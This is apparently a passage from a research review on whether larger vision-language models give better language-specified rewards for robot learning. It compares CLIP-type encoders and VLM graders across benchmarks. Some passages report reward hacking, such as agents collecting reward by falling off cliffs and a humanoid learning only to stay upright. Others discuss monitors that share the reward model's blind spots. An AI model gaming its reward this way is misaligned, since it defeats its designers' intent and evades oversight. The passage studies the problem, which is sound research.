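For longer tasks, one good description of the end state may not be enough, even with a large encoder. *RMTL* used PE-Core-bigG-14-448, a CLIP-type model from 2025, to train a robot arm to pick up a cube. With a single sentence about the final goal, the reward hardly changed while the gripper was still far from the cube, and the arm never succeeded. The full system used three sentences, for approaching, gripping and lifting the cube, and succeeded in about 98% of episodes. It also needed a rule based on the exact distance between gripper and cube, from which it first learned when to switch sentences, and practice from easy starting positions before harder ones. The version with one sentence used the same encoder and the same amount of training,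 so a small model can't explain its failure.

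## Do language-specified rewards improve as the models do?

From their results with the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues drew a forecast: VLMs will become "more and more useful reward models" for a wide range of tasks. Their argument has four steps:

1. Larger CLIP models gave better rewards.
2. The failures came from known weaknesses of current VLMs, such as poor spatial reasoning.
3. Larger and more capable VLMs will mostly overcome these weaknesses.
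4. One sentence will therefore be enough to teach an agent more tasks, including more complicated ones.

The first step holds for the four encoders compared on kneeling and for DeepMind's household tasks, although neither study separates the effect of size from the effects of training data and architecture. The second is a plausible conjecture for the two arm poses but doubtful for standing on one leg, where the robot's round feet may be the problem. The last two steps are predictions, and researchers have since produced much evidence on both.

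"Larger and more capable" covers both the prediction that bigger CLIP-type encoders will lose their blind spots and the prediction that some better kind of model will come along. The second is much easier to believe, but it has little to do with encoder size.

### Pictures that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested whether making CLIP models larger fixes their visual errors. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs of images that look clearly different but that CLIP represents as nearly identical. They selected pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in OpenAI's ViT-L-14 but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an image model trained without any text. The researchers then wrote simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

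For CLIP models, the researchers turned these questions into a test called MMVP-VLM. It has 135 pairs of pictures, 15 for each of nine kinds of detail, such as orientation, number or viewpoint. Each picture has its own description, and a model passes a pair only if it matches both descriptions to the right pictures. Guessing at random for each description would pass 25% of the pairs.

The test resembles a reward more closely than ordinary classification does, because the model has to choose between two pictures for one sentence. But its pass rule is stricter than a reward requires. An encoder that gives the left-facing dog a higher score with both sentences is right about one and wrong about the other, so it fails the pair. Enough cases like this push a model below 25%. An agent trained on only one of the sentences might still get a correct reward, but only by luck.

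These are the results for models that take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L-14 | 0.43 billion | 75.5% | 19.3% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L-14 | 0.43 billion | 79.2% | 23.7% |
| SigLIP ViT-SO-14 | 0.88 billion | 82.0% | 37.8% |
| DFN ViT-H-14 | 0.99 billion | 83.4% | 39.3% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.99 billion | 80.6% | 25.2% |
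| EVA01 ViT-g-14 | 1.14 billion | 78.5% | 23.0% |
| EVA02-E-14+ | 5.04 billion | 82.0% | 33.3% |

The largest model, which Cachet and colleagues chose for their 256 poses, passed fewer pairs than two models with less than a fifth of its parameters. It trailed the best model by only eight pairs, which could be chance, but its extra parameters clearly did not put it ahead. Training data seems to matter more than size. The two ViT-H-14 models are the same size but differ by 14 percentage points, whereas moving from ViT-L-14 to ViT-H-14 within the MetaCLIP family adds 1.5 points, or two pairs.

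The researchers conclude that more parameters and data help with only two of the nine kinds of detail: colour and appearance, and state and condition. EVA02-E-14+ passed two of 15 pairs on orientation and four on position and relations, which is probably the group closest to crossed arms or hands on hips.

With so few pairs, the test can't establish that scale makes no difference to a given kind of detail. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out that one pair changes a group's score by 6.67 points. The pairs were also selected because OpenAI's ViT-L-14 confused them, and *un2CLIP* (2025) calls the collection adversarial to that model. This selection partly explains that model's low score and gave the other models an easier test. The other models still failed most of the pairs, which suggests that CLIP models share many of their blind spots.

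### Newer encoders and retrained ones

SigLIP is a CLIP-type model whose training loss treats each image-caption pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. Its successor, from *SigLIP 2* (2025), is clearly better when connected to a language model that answers questions about pictures, but not on MMVP-VLM. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports that SigLIP 2 passed 35.6% of the pairs at both image resolutions tested, compared with 37.8% and 37.0% for the original SigLIP in the 2024 study. SigLIP 2 again passed two of the 15 orientation pairs.

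SigLIP's advantage over older CLIP models probably doesn't come from its loss either. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) trained both types on the same open dataset and found that SigLIP improved with scale about as much as CLIP, or less.

Within the SigLIP 2 family, larger encoders do not consistently score higher when paired with a language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared these pairings on eleven tests. With one language model, the So400m encoder averaged 54.5 and the larger ViT-G averaged 54.3, both on images 384 pixels wide. With another language model, So400m averaged 54.1 and ViT-G 54.6.

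Retraining an existing encoder can help more than enlarging it. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* trained OpenAI's ViT-L-14 further on long, detailed captions and on pictures before and after a small edit, so that each picture was a close but wrong match for the other's caption. The model's score rose from 18.5% to 30.4%, not far below that of the five-billion-parameter EVA02-E-14+, but it still got only one of the 15 orientation pairs right. SigLIP 2 got just one more pair right overall after the same retraining. The paper reports the same nine group scores for one of its two retrained SigLIP 2 models and a retrained DFN model, which is probably a copying error.

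Other groups report similar gains for the same OpenAI encoder. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) reports an improvement of 14.1%. The method in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* reached an average of 24.2% over three seeds.

The missing details may already be inside the encoders. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) used features from CLIP and SigLIP encoders to accurately estimate how far objects in a picture were rotated. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced a family of CLIP-type models from Meta, reports that the best embeddings for many tasks are in the middle layers of the network. The CLIP reward, however, uses only the cosine similarity between the final image embedding and the embedding of a sentence.

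So an encoder may represent the position of a limb even though the cosine similarity hardly depends on it. This would fit Cachet and colleagues' finding that "left hand in the air" and "right hand in the air" have almost the same text embedding. In that case, training a small layer on the encoder's features could help more with the failed poses than using a larger encoder.

All of these tests use ordinary pictures, and none of the papers reports training a humanoid. The closest work to a new attempt at the 2023 poses is Cachet and colleagues' search for poses with EVA02-E-14+ and another team's training of a robot arm with a Perception Encoder model. A direct test would be inexpensive. DFN's ViT-H-14 did best on MMVP-VLM and has about two fifths as many parameters as ViT-bigG-14, so someone could use each model to train the original humanoid to cross its arms, then compare the results.

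### When the agent searches for mistakes

A fixed test measures how often a model is wrong, but a single wrong pose that outscores the goal can mislead an agent, as in the squatting example.

Rocamonde and colleagues saw some behaviour that looked like reward hacking in preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models, but it disappeared entirely with larger ones. They were somewhat surprised to find so little reward hacking. This fits their argument, but it is little more than an anecdote because they did not describe the behaviour or count how often it occurred. They called robustness against optimization the first major open question and expected the answer to depend on both the supervising model's size and the agent's strength.

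A simple model shows why both matter. Suppose that a share ε of the poses an agent might try are wrong but score higher than the goal. If the agent tries N unrelated poses, the chance that it finds at least one of these is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

| Share of wrong poses that outscore the goal | Agent tries 1,000 poses | Agent tries 100,000 poses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% |

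A better encoder that makes such poses ten times rarer protects against the weaker agent but not the stronger one. The numbers are only illustrative, because real poses are related to one another and the agents can't reach many of them. But they show why finding no reward hacking in one experiment is weak evidence that a longer run or a better learning algorithm would also avoid it.

The same caution applies to the household and phone tasks. Baumli and colleagues looked for reward hacking, which they defined as the model's reward continuing to rise while the true reward drops, and did not find it within their training budget. They did find a systematic gap between the two rewards. An agent can earn some undeserved reward without meeting this definition, as long as it doesn't get worse at the real task.

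Later evidence is mixed. Huang and colleagues' game-playing agents collected reward for falling off cliffs. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took a policy that had learned simulated robot tasks by imitation and succeeded 55.6% of the time, then trained it for about 768,000 more steps with rewards from various models. When Qwen3-VL, a general model with 8 billion parameters, judged progress without extra training, success fell slightly to 54.4%. With TOPReward, which uses the probability that a model answers "true" when asked whether the task is complete, success fell to 51.1%. Each number describes a single trained policy and varies by one to three points between evaluations, so only the drop to 51.1% is clearly larger than the noise. That drop may reflect reward hacking or a reward too noisy to learn from.

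Success rose to 58.9% with a reward model that Wu and colleagues had trained for the purpose. They also measured how well the model's scores separated good states from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.87 on recordings of the original policy and 0.95 on recordings of the policy trained with the reward. If the agent had learned to exploit the model's mistakes, the second number should have been lower. But the run was short, with only 30 updates to the policy.

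### What one sentence leaves out

Rocamonde and colleagues expected some problems to remain even with much better models. A reward will be wrong if the sentence doesn't describe what the person wants in enough detail, which they thought more likely for complex tasks. The sentence for kneeling, for example, doesn't specify one knee or two, and the raters of 2023 and 2024 applied different standards. Even a perfect image-text model could not have determined which standard was right, so better models don't by themselves support the fourth step of the argument.

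In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly note that language can leave out physical details, especially in longer tasks with more contact between robot and objects. They add that a single picture may not show how far a task has progressed. A half-open drawer could mean that the robot is opening it or has just undone its own work. The 2023 reward scores each frame separately, so a larger encoder would not resolve this ambiguity.

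Rocamonde and colleagues suggested specifying complex tasks in several steps, for example with a model that can discuss the task with the user. They also considered it crucial to monitor agents independently of the reward. A monitor is independent only if its mistakes differ from those of the reward model. *Eyes Wide Shut?* compared CLIP with two question-answering models built on its image encoder, LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP. Both models' scores on the nine kinds of visual detail correlated with CLIP's at more than 0.7. If one of them monitored a robot trained with the CLIP reward, it would probably miss many of the errors that the reward had introduced.

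The team saw the humanoid as a toy model of AI oversight, so even agents that pursue the wrong goal would be useful to them. Researchers could test better forms of oversight on such agents.

### Asking a model which picture is better

By July 2026, Zhang and colleagues had described scores from CLIP and similar untrained graders as a "semantic prior" rather than a calibrated measure of progress. The scores reflect what a picture is about, but researchers often have to rescale them, apply a threshold or use the change between frames before an agent can learn from them. For example, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, plotted a CLIP-type reward while an expert opened a door, and it followed the progress only partly and with a lot of noise.

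Many researchers now use generative VLMs, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, gave such models two pictures and asked which was closer to the goal. They tested each model on 100 pairs from each of ten tasks, including balancing a pole, opening a drawer and milking a cow in the game Minecraft. The averages below are calculated from their results:

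| Judge | Average accuracy | Worst task | Best task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 70% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 68% | 60% | 81% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 67% | 52% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 63% | 50% | 76% |
| InternVL2.5 (8 billion) | 53% | 32% | 69% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | 51% | 7% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 51% | 50% | 54% |

The best generative model did far better than CLIP, but not all generative models beat CLIP. Gemma 3 scored exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer, since each answer was correct for half of the pairs. Among Qwen, InternVL and Gemma, the larger models scored worse. They come from different developers, so this doesn't show that size hurts, only that other differences between models can easily outweigh size.

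CLIP did worst on the drawer, where it chose the right picture only 7% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so its scores did respond to the drawer, but in the wrong direction. A larger encoder or a different sentence might correct this. Chen and colleagues tested only ViT-L-14, one of the encoders with which the humanoid failed to kneel, so their comparison doesn't show how the largest CLIP models would do.

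The VLM's answers train two small networks, so their agents don't query the VLM at every step. One network scores the current picture, and the other estimates whether the agent has made progress since an earlier one. With a reward that combines both outputs, agents milked a cow in 95% of attempts, compared with 37% for the CLIP reward, and hunted one in 52%, compared with 2%. The new method succeeded in every attempt at the six simpler tasks, and the CLIP reward did so on three of them.

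CLIP succeeded completely on three tasks, but on two of them, straightening a rope and playing soccer, it had labeled only 54% and 56% of the pairs correctly. Accuracy on sampled pairs is evidently a poor predictor of whether a policy will learn. The success rates are also rough, since they come from three seeds with five episodes each, using the best checkpoint.

Ghosh and colleagues used a CLIP-type model less ambitiously, to compare two short recordings of the agent, much as people did for Christiano and colleagues. When the model's comparison seems unreliable, the program may instead ask a person, whose answers also help adapt the model to the task. On five robot-arm tasks, the method matched or exceeded the success of earlier methods with up to half as many human judgements. This reduction is useful, but the method still needs some of the human feedback that a CLIP reward was meant to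 replace.

### Reward formulas and recorded movement

For humanoids, GROVE based only part of the reward on pictures. It added a formula written by a language model to specify the goal more precisely. In one experiment, it also used a controller trained on recordings of people, which helped the agent find movements that it might never discover by chance.

In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) show how much the second job can matter. They gave GPT-5 videos of people failing at a task, such as a backflip or a jump onto a box. For each video, GPT-5 inferred what the person was trying to do, wrote three candidate reward formulas and estimated when the attempt went wrong. A simulated humanoid first learned to copy the person's movement up to about that point, then learned to finish the task using the formula that worked best.

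With both parts, the robot succeeded in 41.7% of attempts at the backflip, 56.3% at the handstand, 75.8% at the box jump and at least 99% at three easier tasks. With only the formula, it succeeded in 0% of attempts at all six, but it rarely fell, with survival rates between 94.6% and 100%. It had apparently learned to stay safe instead of attempting the task, and several of the formulas included small rewards for staying upright.

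GPT-5 is far more capable than any CLIP model, and its reward formulas used exact contacts and positions instead of pixels. The reward was good enough for the robot to complete the tasks once it had a movement to start from. So for difficult movements, the main obstacle can be finding the behaviour, and a better reward doesn't solve that. This may also be why the 2023 robot never crossed its arms.

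Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models*, let one model correct another's formula. They worked with a simulated human body that has 206 joints and 700 muscles. Their system, MoVLR, repeats the following steps:

1. A language model writes a reward formula as code.
2. A planning program controls the body so as to maximize the reward. This takes minutes, whereas training a policy would take hours or days.
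3. A VLM compares a video of the result with the best attempt so far, keeps the better one and describes what is wrong with it.
4. The language model revises the formula using that description.

The VLM is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also the best judge in Chen and colleagues' test. It never provides a reward during control, so the planner can't exploit its mistakes frame by frame. If it ranks a bad attempt higher, the next formula will probably not work better, and the system can reject that formula. On flat, sloped and rough ground, the body walked further with MoVLR than with two other automatic methods, but slightly less far than with a formula designed by people. On the two tasks with objects, pouring from a bottle and turning a cube, MoVLR made smaller errors than every other method, including the human design.

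This approach still uses language to specify the task and should benefit from better models. But the formulas need the positions of joints and objects, which a simulator provides but a real robot often can't measure. That limitation was one of the main reasons for using pictures.

### Is the larger model the better grader?

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *RoboReward*. They gave 22 VLMs a task description and a video of a real robot, and asked for a progress score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The test has 2,831 videos covering 14 types of robot. A model's error is the average distance between its scores and the correct scores, which people had checked. A model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

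Four pairs of models allow a comparison within a family. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, but "mini" and "Flash" are the smaller versions.

| Family | Error of the smaller model | Error of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4 and 8 billion parameters) | 1.032 | 0.892 |
| RoboReward (4 and 8 billion) | 0.845 | 0.665 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash and Pro) | 0.943 | 0.902 |
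| GPT-5 (mini and full) | 0.691 | 0.811 |

The larger model was better in three of the four families. The exception was GPT-5, which did clearly worse than GPT-5 mini, though both were among the best models in the test. In each family, the same model also did better on the 1,000 videos that include robots' natural failures, where GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.862 and GPT-5 had an error of 1.028. Size evidently helps in most cases but doesn't guarantee a better grader, even within one family.

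The best of the 22 models was RoboReward 8B, a small model made by further training Qwen3-VL 8B on about 45,000 scored robot videos. It beat GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had an error of 0.851. The 4-billion-parameter RoboReward also beat the original Qwen3-VL 8B, so the extra training helped more than doubling the model's size. The general models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may have caught up.

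The gain depended on including failures in the training data. Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by pairing a video with the wrong instruction or by cutting a successful video short. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to clean the pot. When they trained the smaller model without these failures, its error was 1.450, considerably worse than before any training.

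No model was reliable on every robot. GPT-5 had an error of 0.28 on one collection of videos and 1.37 on another. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one collection, 0.40, but an error of 1.49 on another. A low average error over many robots therefore gives little assurance that a model will be accurate on a new robot.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether better grading leads to better robots. In three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy correlated with the success of the trained policy at 0.83. They then trained a real robot arm, which received one score at the end of each attempt:

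| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained specifically for robotics, had an error of 0.906 on the videos. Each success rate comes from only 20 attempts, so RoboReward's lower success rate than the person's could be due to chance, but its lead on the toy monkey is too large to be explained that way.

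RoboReward 8B did well on this benchmark but not on Wu and colleagues' simulated tasks. There, it lowered the policy's success rate from 55.6% to 53.4%, while Robometer, another trained grader with half as many parameters, raised it to 57.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which learned to score complete episodes but here had to give a reward every ten steps. There was also little room for improvement, since even the simulator's own reward raised the success rate to only 60.7%.

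Larger graders are also slow. Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model takes about 0.36 seconds to produce one progress score. At that speed, scoring all 10 million of the 2023 humanoid's frames one after another would have taken about 42 days. Wu and colleagues request a score only every tenth step and reuse it in between. Requesting scores twice as often did not improve the results.

Their real-robot experiment avoids the delay by scoring recordings afterward. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, had a model score them, and trained the policy to imitate the high-scoring attempts. They compared the original Qwen3-VL 8B with their own version, which they trained on videos of robots and people, treating later frames as closer to completion.

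| Task | Before | Scored by the original model | Scored by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stacking a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Opening a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pulling a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The original model was excellent for the tissue and harmful for the drawer, and a user could not have predicted this from the two sentences. Both graders have the same number of parameters and received the same prompts, so the difference on the drawer, 11 successes in 60 attempts compared with 37, probably comes from the additional training.
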